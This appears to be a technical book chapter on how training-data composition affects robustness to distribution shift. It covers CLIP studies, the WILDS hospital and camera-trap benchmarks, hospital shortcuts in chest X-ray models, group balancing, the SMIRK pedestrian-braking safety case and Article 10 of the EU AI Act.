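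"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" concludes that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training distribution. Captions help indirectly because they let developers collect varied images without labeling them all. The experiments show that the choice of images matters, but they do not isolate diversity, because YFCC and ImageNet differ in many ways, including how people selected the pictures. The source website alone does not explain the difference in robustness, because YFCC's images and much of ImageNet came from Flickr.

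### Mixing web sources

If variety were the main cause, combining several data sources should produce a more robust model. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested this with six image-text datasets.

| Collection | Source | Pairs used |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 15 million |
| LAION | Web pages in the Common Crawl archive | 15 million |
| Conceptual Captions | Unspecified web pages | 12 million |
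| RedCaps | Reddit | 12 million |
| Shutterstock | Stock photographs | 15 million |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5 million |

No collection was best under every shift. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the others on ImageNet-R. All six collections gave about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Wikipedia's images, though carefully curated, did not necessarily do better than collections with little filtering.

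The researchers then trained models on an equal mixture of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The models' effective robustness was between that of models trained only on YFCC and models trained only on LAION, and it shifted smoothly between the two as the proportions changed. Training on all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy as the smaller equal mixture, so having fewer images from each collection did not cause the dilution.

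A simple mathematical model shows why this can happen. It represents a training set with two classes by the direction $\theta$ that separates them, and each test set by a direction and a signal-to-noise measure $r$, which is higher for easier tests. If accuracies are converted to points on a standard normal curve, shifted accuracy is proportional to ordinary accuracy, with slope

$$\frac{\cos(\theta_{\text{shift}}, \theta)\, r_{\text{shift}}}{\cos(\theta_{\text{ord}}, \theta)\, r_{\text{ord}}}$$

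The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and falls as they diverge. For the same ordinary accuracy, a higher slope means better accuracy under the shift. The slope does not depend on the number of training examples.

Suppose both tests have the same $r$, the ordinary test's direction is (1, 0), and the shifted test's is (0.6, 0.8). A source with direction (1, 0) has a slope of 0.60, and one with direction (0.96, 0.28) has a slope of 0.83. An equal mixture of the two has their average direction, (0.98, 0.14), and a slope of 0.71. If accuracy on the ordinary test is 84%, accuracy on the shifted test would be 72% with the first source, 80% with the second and 76% with the mixture. This calculation is for a linear classifier, so it is only a possible explanation for CLIP's behaviour.

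When developers don't know which shift their model will face, a mixture of sources could be a reasonable compromise, because the best source for sketches was not the best for ObjectNet. Even if mixing dilutes effective robustness, a model trained on a larger mixture could still be more accurate on every test. To avoid training a new model for each mixture, Nguyen and colleagues suggest averaging the outputs of models trained on the separate sources. The averaged outputs closely predicted the effective robustness of a model trained on the combined data.

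Under the same mathematical model, filtering can help. Keeping the training examples that match the predictions of an already more robust model should produce a more robust successor. LAION's creators did something similar when they used an original CLIP model to remove pairs whose image and text had a similarity below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation requires CLIP to be more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered data, but they did not test this.

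### Training images close to the test images

The robustness tests were designed for networks trained on ImageNet, which contains few drawings. A large web collection may contain many, including copies of the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million image-text pairs, contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

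CLIP was also more accurate on test images that resembled its training images. It classified 35% of sketches correctly when LAION had nothing similar, and up to 69% when LAION contained a duplicate. The similar training images may not have caused the higher accuracy, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and more likely to appear on the web.

The researchers therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. They started with the 200 million LAION pairs left after removing repetitive images and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, then removed every LAION image that was closer to the test image than that one, so the remaining training data were no closer to the test images than ImageNet was. For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, they removed every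 LAION image with a similarity to the sketch above 0.6.

| Images removed from training | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

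Removing training images similar to those in ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points, to 44.8%. A standard ImageNet network with the same accuracy on ordinary test images would be expected to classify only about 14% of the sketches correctly. Near copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

However, the rule left many other drawings in the training data. A sketch of a cat might remain after the rule removed sketches of dogs, and could still teach the network how sketches represent fur or outlines. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and did not claim to have measured accuracy on a truly unfamiliar style.

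The researchers also built a smaller training set by removing the images least similar to the six tests. CLIP trained on the remaining 100 million image-text pairs was about as accurate as CLIP trained on 200 million. This shows that many web images add little to accuracy on these tests. It is weak evidence about other shifts, because they used the test images to choose the training data.

### Removing a whole visual style

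*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) removed as many drawings and other renditions as possible. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image was generally natural if it kept fine textures, as a photograph does, and a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. The researchers then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the 200 million images. They set the thresholds strictly enough that about 98% of the images placed in a group belonged there.

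At least 7.9% of the LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. After images close to any of the six tests were removed, the 2023 study's training set still contained more than 11 million renditions, at least 6.4% of the total.

The strict thresholds produced a set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions. The researchers trained CLIP from scratch on the natural images, on versions of that set with some images replaced by renditions, and on a random LAION sample of the same size. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

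| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained on natural images, without renditions, was only about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as the model trained on the random sample. This ratio was stable for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The figure of 17.8% may be slightly too high, because a classifier with 98% precision could have left about a million unsuitable images in the natural set.

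The random sample's advantage seems to come from its renditions rather than from general variety, although it also contained many ambiguous images, such as collages. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions was enough to match the random sample, without adding any ambiguous images (second row of the table).

The two removal experiments are therefore consistent. CLIP does not need training images that closely match each test sketch, but it benefits greatly from training on other renditions. The sizes of the two declines are not directly comparable, because the 2023 models were trained on about 200 million images and the full ImageNet training set.

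Variety among natural images also helped somewhat. Across ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, CLIP trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on ordinary LAION data. Exposure to renditions cannot explain this robustness, though LAION's photographs might resemble these test sets in other ways. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what they learned from photographs transferred to renditions.

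Mayilvahanan and colleagues also looked for the best ratio of renditions to natural images. Their paper gives two different ranges, 1:1 to 3:1 and 1:3 to 1:1, which overlap only at 1:1.

Overlap between training and test styles makes a robustness test less informative about unfamiliar styles, much as classes seen in pretraining complicate tests of OOD detectors. But the overlap isn't a defect in the model, since training on drawings is a sensible way to improve a model that has to recognise them.

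### Later work on training mixtures

The cat-and-dog example leaves open whether a model can combine a style it has seen with an object it has seen only in another style. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) tests this by training CLIP on mixtures with controlled styles and controlled classes within each style. CLIP needed varied training styles to recognise objects in a completely new style, and also to recognise them in a style it had seen only with other classes. If training included a poorly chosen subset of the classes in the test style, CLIP could do worse on the remaining classes than if it had never seen that style.

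One possible reason is that a network learns to associate a style with the few classes that appear in it. If every sketch in training shows an animal, the network may treat the sketch style as evidence for an animal. Adding a small amount of data in a new style could therefore do harm if it covers only some classes. Kempf and colleagues found that success depended on the network using shared internal features for different styles, starting in its middle layers.

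Gaps in training data also matter for language models. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that safety classifiers often missed kinds of failure absent from their training data.

Filtering web data for quality can help image-text models handle some image changes but not others. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four large CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data. The model trained on strictly filtered data was particularly vulnerable when geometric shapes covered part of an image, while the one trained on several curated sources did consistently well. Using a much larger collection without further quality control brought little benefit over a 400-million-pair version. The models came from different developers, so their training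 methods may also have differed.

On ImageNet-R, all four had similar failure rates, between 6.3% and 9.5%. The paper suggests that robustness to artistic styles is largely independent of the training data. However, the experiment without renditions suggests that artwork in the training data mattered most. All four collections probably included plenty of it, so the comparison did not test its effect.

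### The choice of baseline

All these measurements of effective robustness use ImageNet accuracy as the ordinary score, even for models that were not trained on ImageNet. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this favours models trained on other data.

Suppose an ImageNet network is 70% accurate on ImageNet and 50% accurate on a test set of web images, while a CLIP model is 50% accurate on ImageNet and 70% accurate on the web images. Both models are 45% accurate on a third, shifted test set. If ImageNet is the baseline, CLIP appears more robust because its accuracy on the shifted images is higher than expected from its low ImageNet accuracy. The ImageNet network appears more robust for the same reason if the web images are the baseline.

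Shi and colleagues found this reversal in practice. On ImageNetV2, models trained on YFCC looked more robust than ImageNet models when the baseline was ImageNet, and mostly less robust when it was a test set drawn from YFCC. They therefore proposed using both ordinary scores, $x$ and $y$, to predict accuracy under the shift:

$$\text{logit}(\beta(x,y)) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

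The table gives the average effective robustness, in percentage points, of 14 CLIP models trained on up to 15 million LAION pairs.

| Shifted test set | ImageNet baseline | ImageNet and LAION baselines |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 |

A formula with two scores always fits at least as well as one with a single score, but the improvement was large. On ImageNet-R, the share of variation it explained rose from 22% to 98%. For larger LAION models that were not used to fit the formula, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points with one baseline to 1.3 with two, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

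Shi and colleagues adjust for accuracy on a test set taken from LAION and conclude that zero-shot CLIP models do not have better effective robustness than standard classifiers. This does not contradict the evidence that training data explain CLIP's accuracy under shift. The test set, like LAION itself, includes some renditions such as drawings, so the adjustment removes part of the benefit of having trained on them. It doesn't change how many drawings CLIP classifies correctly, which is what matters to someone choosing a model for drawings.

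The two-baseline measure is suited to testing whether a model does better under a shift than its performance on familiar data would suggest. It requires a test set from each model's training distribution. Shi and colleagues made theirs by matching captions to class names, which can produce wrong labels. Their method also does not directly apply to models with private training data, such as OpenAI's original CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP* instead studies shifts away from ImageNet in particular, so it keeps ImageNet as its reference.

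## Training sets for hospitals, camera traps and cars

The robustness tests for CLIP all use ImageNet's classes. A hospital laboratory may instead need to know whether a tumour detector will work on slides from its own scanner, and an ecologist whether a network will recognise animals photographed by a newly installed camera. Developers of such systems often have data from several sites and must decide how to combine them.

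### Holding out whole hospitals and cameras

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with distribution shifts that arise in real use. One contains about 456,000 small image patches from slides of lymph nodes, and the network has to decide whether the centre of each patch contains tumour tissue. Five hospitals in the Netherlands each supplied ten slides. Three hospitals' slides are used for training, a fourth's for choosing the network's settings, and the fifth's for the final test. The researchers chose the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive.

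A random split of the patches would have put every hospital's colours in the training data, so a high score would have been weak evidence of how well the network would work at a new hospital.

Another dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which take pictures when they detect heat or movement. It has 182 classes, including one for empty photographs. The researchers split the photographs by camera, randomly assigning 243 cameras to training, 32 to choosing settings and 48 to the test. For comparison, they also tested the network on photographs the training cameras took on other days.

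The main score for wildlife is *macro F1*, the average of the F-measures for each class, which gives a rare species as much weight as a common one. On a test with 95 turkeys and 5 ocelots, a network that labels every animal "turkey" has an accuracy of 95%. Its macro F1 is only 0.49, the average of its F-measures of 0.97 for turkeys and 0 for ocelots.

| Task | Measure | Training sites | New sites |
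|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Wildlife | Macro F1 | 0.470 | 0.310 |
| Wildlife | Accuracy | 75.7% | 71.6% |

On the wildlife images, macro F1 fell much more than accuracy, which suggests that the network's performance dropped most on the less common species. Part of the difference may come from the test sets having different mixes of species. Each camera has a fixed background and its own regular animals, so covariate shift and label shift occur together. Koh and colleagues think the network probably learned to expect particular species in particular places.

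The tumour accuracy of 93.2% probably overestimates accuracy on new patients at the training hospitals, because the test patches came from the same slides as the training patches. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of networks pretrained on pathology images, treats its own ID results on these data as an upper bound for this reason.

The fifth hospital's slides could also be harder to classify. To check, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested the network on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so at least half of the drop came from not training on that hospital's slides. Prior work suggests differences in staining are the main cause. Scanners may contribute too, since *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that three of the five hospitals shared a scanner type and the other two each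 used a different one.

That single slide helped more than any of three training methods designed for distribution shift. One of them, CORAL, penalises differences between the network's features for different sites. It reached 59.5% on the tumour test, and the other two reached 64.2% and 68.4%, all below ordinary training. On the wildlife data, CORAL raised macro F1 slightly, to 0.328, and the other two lowered it. If a new hospital can label even a few of its own images, doing so may therefore be a better use of effort than these training methods. Methods for choosing which examples to label on a limited budget then become relevant.

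### Differences between new sites

Accuracy at one new hospital is a poor guide to accuracy at another. In the original tumour experiment, accuracy was 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. This gap arose partly because the researchers used the fourth hospital to decide when to stop training. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reran the experiment without using either hospital for that decision. Accuracy was 96.6% on patches from the training hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two new ones.

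Accuracy at the fifth hospital also depended on chance, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points over ten training runs that differed only in their random starting points. Some of the networks did well at every hospital, but they could not be reliably identified from their results at the other four hospitals.

*PRISM* tested eight pretrained networks on all 20 ordered pairs of the five hospitals, training on one and testing on the other. How well a network's confidence matched its accuracy depended mostly on the test hospital. These comparisons include few patients, because each hospital's tumour patches come mainly from two or three slides.

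Later methods do much better on the tumour test. A self-supervised vision transformer from July 2024 has the highest accuracy, 95.4%, in Wizwand's list of published results, *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*. Ordinary training with targeted data augmentation reached 92.1%. Both figures are close to or above the original accuracy at the training hospitals. But researchers have compared many methods on the same ten slides, so some of the improvement may be specific to the test hospital.

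Progress on wildlife has been slower. The best macro F1 in Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)* is 0.46, from December 2022, still just below the original network's score at familiar cameras. The method, FLYP, used a large vision transformer. Ordinary training with a large transformer had already reached 0.414, so the choice of network probably accounts for much of the gain. CLIP is robust to sketches and renditions, but *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that zero-shot CLIP scored low on the wildlife photographs and that fine-tuning improved it substantially.

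These two cases do not show how often a new site lowers performance, because Koh and colleagues deliberately selected shifts that did. They also list shifts that had no such effect, including a change of location in a dataset for recognising objects on roads.

### When a second hospital makes a network worse

Adding training data from more sites might reduce the errors caused by unfamiliar ones. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less*, using four public collections of chest X-rays and treating each as a hospital. They trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on the same images plus those of a second hospital, then tested each network on both hospitals. With nine labels, such as pneumonia and "no finding", this gave 108 comparisons.

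They measured *worst-group accuracy*, which here is the lowest accuracy among four groups, the patients with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals. Like macro F1, it reveals failures that average accuracy can hide.

Adding images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though that hospital was one of the two in the test.

The cause appears to be a difference in disease rates. The table covers pneumonia in two of the collections, MIMIC and NIH. The last column gives an example of a patient whose lungs show a pattern 20 times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it.

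| Training images | Total | With pneumonia | Rate | Probability of pneumonia given the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 243,000 | 16,600 | 6.82% | 59% |
| NIH | 113,000 | 1,500 | 1.31% | 21% |
| Both, hospital unknown | 356,000 | 18,100 | 5.07% | 52% |

The probabilities come from multiplying the odds of disease by 20. At MIMIC, the odds rise from 0.0682/0.9318, or 0.073, to 1.46, which is a probability of 59%. At NIH, they rise from 0.013 to 0.27, a probability of 21%.

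A network trained only on MIMIC has no data showing that pneumonia is less common at NIH. If it interprets the pattern in the same way at both hospitals, it diagnoses pneumonia in both patients. A network trained on both collections can learn to recognise the hospital from the image and adjust its prediction. It then misses the NIH patient's pneumonia, although the lungs look the same as the MIMIC patient's.

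Image-text models trained on a mixture of web sources were more robust than models trained on the worst source alone, but less robust than those trained on the best. A model trained on data from two hospitals can do worse than one trained on data from a single hospital, because combining the data can create a correlation between hospital and diagnosis that neither hospital's data contained. The tumour dataset in *WILDS* avoids this problem because each hospital contributes equal numbers of tumour and normal patches.

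Compton and colleagues found several signs that their networks used this shortcut. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for groups whose labels could be predicted correctly from the hospital alone and fell for the others. The hospital was also easy to recognise, since a network trained to identify which of the four collections an X-ray came from was 73% accurate using a square of 8 × 8 pixels, compared with 25% for guessing. Networks trained only to detect disease had features that separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from their training data.

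Using each hospital's disease rate as a shortcut improves average accuracy if the rates stay the same. But it makes the model miss more sick patients at the hospital where the disease is rare, and it becomes wrong for everyone if the rates change. A lower threshold for diagnosis would find some of these patients, so the choice of threshold may account for some of the missed diagnoses.

More data can still outweigh the harm. When the combined training set was no larger than the original one, the share of comparisons that got worse rose from 43% to 51%. Adding a second hospital's data almost always helped with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but usually hurt with pneumonia. The researchers suggest that networks rely more on the hospital when the disease is hard to see. For most diseases, the added data did more harm the lower the second hospital's disease rate was relative to the original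 hospital's.

### Balancing the groups

A developer can remove the correlation by discarding images until the hospitals have the same disease rate. To raise NIH's pneumonia rate to MIMIC's, the developer would keep all of the roughly 1,500 images with pneumonia but discard 82% of the 111,500 without it, leaving about 20,200.

When Compton and colleagues balanced their data in this way, results improved in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt performance, but the balanced pair of hospitals beat the single hospital in only 33 of those 45. Of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped without balancing, balancing made the network worse in 26, probably because it discarded useful images.

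Balancing disease rates across hospitals can also leave part of the shortcut in place. A grey haze on an X-ray might come from disease or from one hospital's scanner. The haze is then weaker evidence of disease at that hospital, so knowing which hospital took the X-ray still helps the network predict disease.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, report more favourable results with a stricter form of balancing. They reduced every group to the size of the smallest, which made both the groups and the classes equally common. They used two image datasets and two text datasets. In one of the image datasets, birds are pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the network has to tell land birds from water birds. Most birds appear in front of their usual habitat, so the network can use the background as a shortcut.

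The smallest group in the bird dataset has 56 images. Balancing the four groups therefore keeps 224 of the 4,795 training images, less than 5%, yet worst-group accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.1%. The networks had already learned general features from ImageNet, which may be why so few images were enough.

| Training method | Uses group labels in training | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
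| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% |
| Discard images or texts to balance classes | No | 69.6% |
| Sample rare classes more often | No | 76.2% |
| Sample rare groups more often | Yes | 78.4% |
| Discard images or texts to balance groups | Yes | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% |

Group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, had the best average, but most of its lead came from one text dataset. Balancing by discarding data was about seven times as fast, and Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first. They also found that group labels mattered most for choosing among trained networks. When the validation data lacked these labels, the average for group-balanced training fell by 10.4 points.

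None of these methods can balance a group that is missing from the training data. This may explain why Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56% to 70% in the *WILDS* test on online comments, where every group appeared in training, but did not help with new hospitals or cameras.

### A training set built to a written specification

Developers can also decide in advance what a network must handle and build the training set to match. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues did this in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) for SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. They built and tested it entirely in a driving simulator and warn against using it in a real vehicle. They aimed to publish a complete *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its stated use.

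The operating conditions are narrow. The car travels at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

The researchers then wrote requirements for the data under four headings.

| Quality | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|
| Relevant | Images show a road within the operating conditions, from the car's camera position |
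| Complete | Pedestrians appear at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, at all angles, and sometimes partly hidden |
| Balanced | The data represent gender and age fairly |
| Accurate | Each box drawn around a pedestrian contains the whole person and is at most 10% too large |

Scripts generated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, as OOD objects. The simulator had the position of every object, so it could label each image exactly. Automatic checks covered properties such as distance, position and colour.

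The pedestrians were eight simulated figures, and the researchers put each figure in only one part of the data, much as *WILDS* does with hospitals. The development data, which included the training images, had two men and one woman, all adults in ordinary or business clothes. The final verification data had a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The data as a whole therefore met the requirement to include every type of pedestrian, but the network never trained on a child or a construction worker.

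When the radar detects an object that the car could hit within four seconds, a network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks the area around the detection and flags the image as OOD if the reconstruction error is too large. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone or cube changed the error too little to be detected.

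The monitor is meant to prevent *ghost braking*, where the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. This can be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. Failing to detect a pedestrian is also likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake.

The table shows the results on the verification data. A false detection can also be a badly placed box around a real pedestrian.

| Measure | Required | Without monitor | With monitor |
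|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The monitor rejected every simple shape and reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. Without it, the system would have failed the requirement on false detections. However, missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system met all its requirements, but with the monitor it failed the written requirement that at most 1% of five-image sequences contain two or more misses. The limit in their results table is 3%.

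All 2,762 additional misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 92% of them were images of men. The only man in the verification data was the construction worker, so the monitor seems to have rejected many images of him because he looked unlike the training figures. These images are valid OOD inputs, and the system should brake for them. Once the monitor rejects an object, even by mistake, it ignores that object in all later images.

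In simulated driving, the full system started to brake immediately in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The system never braked for a simple shape in 13 further scenarios. Four of the pedestrian scenarios involved the construction worker, and the car stayed at least 27 metres away each time, so these four are weak evidence about how the monitor behaves at closer range.

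The simulator also made the OOD test easier than a real road would. Scenes contained only scripted objects, and the only OOD objects were five plain shapes. One of them, the cylinder, was in the development data, and Borg and colleagues found that including it was essential for teaching the network to tell pedestrians from the other shapes. An animal or a plastic bag might be much harder to reject.

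### Legal requirements for training data

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets similar requirements for the training, validation and test data of high-risk AI systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. They must also suit the places and circumstances in which people will use the system. Providers must keep track of where the data came from and how they prepared them, and look for gaps and harmful biases.

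The article sets no numerical limits, such as a minimum number of hospitals or an acceptable drop in accuracy at a new one, so providers must turn its general terms into testable requirements, as SMIRK's developers did with distances and angles. Adding a hospital to make the data more representative would not be enough by itself, because the new data could introduce the shortcut found in the X-ray experiments.

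Checking for such problems requires group labels, some of which, such as ethnicity or health, are sensitive personal data. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 Digital Omnibus amendment extends this permission to other AI systems and models when the processing is strictly necessary.

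The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 10. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, a category that NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing* treats separately. Article 10 does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle-approval law, but the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.
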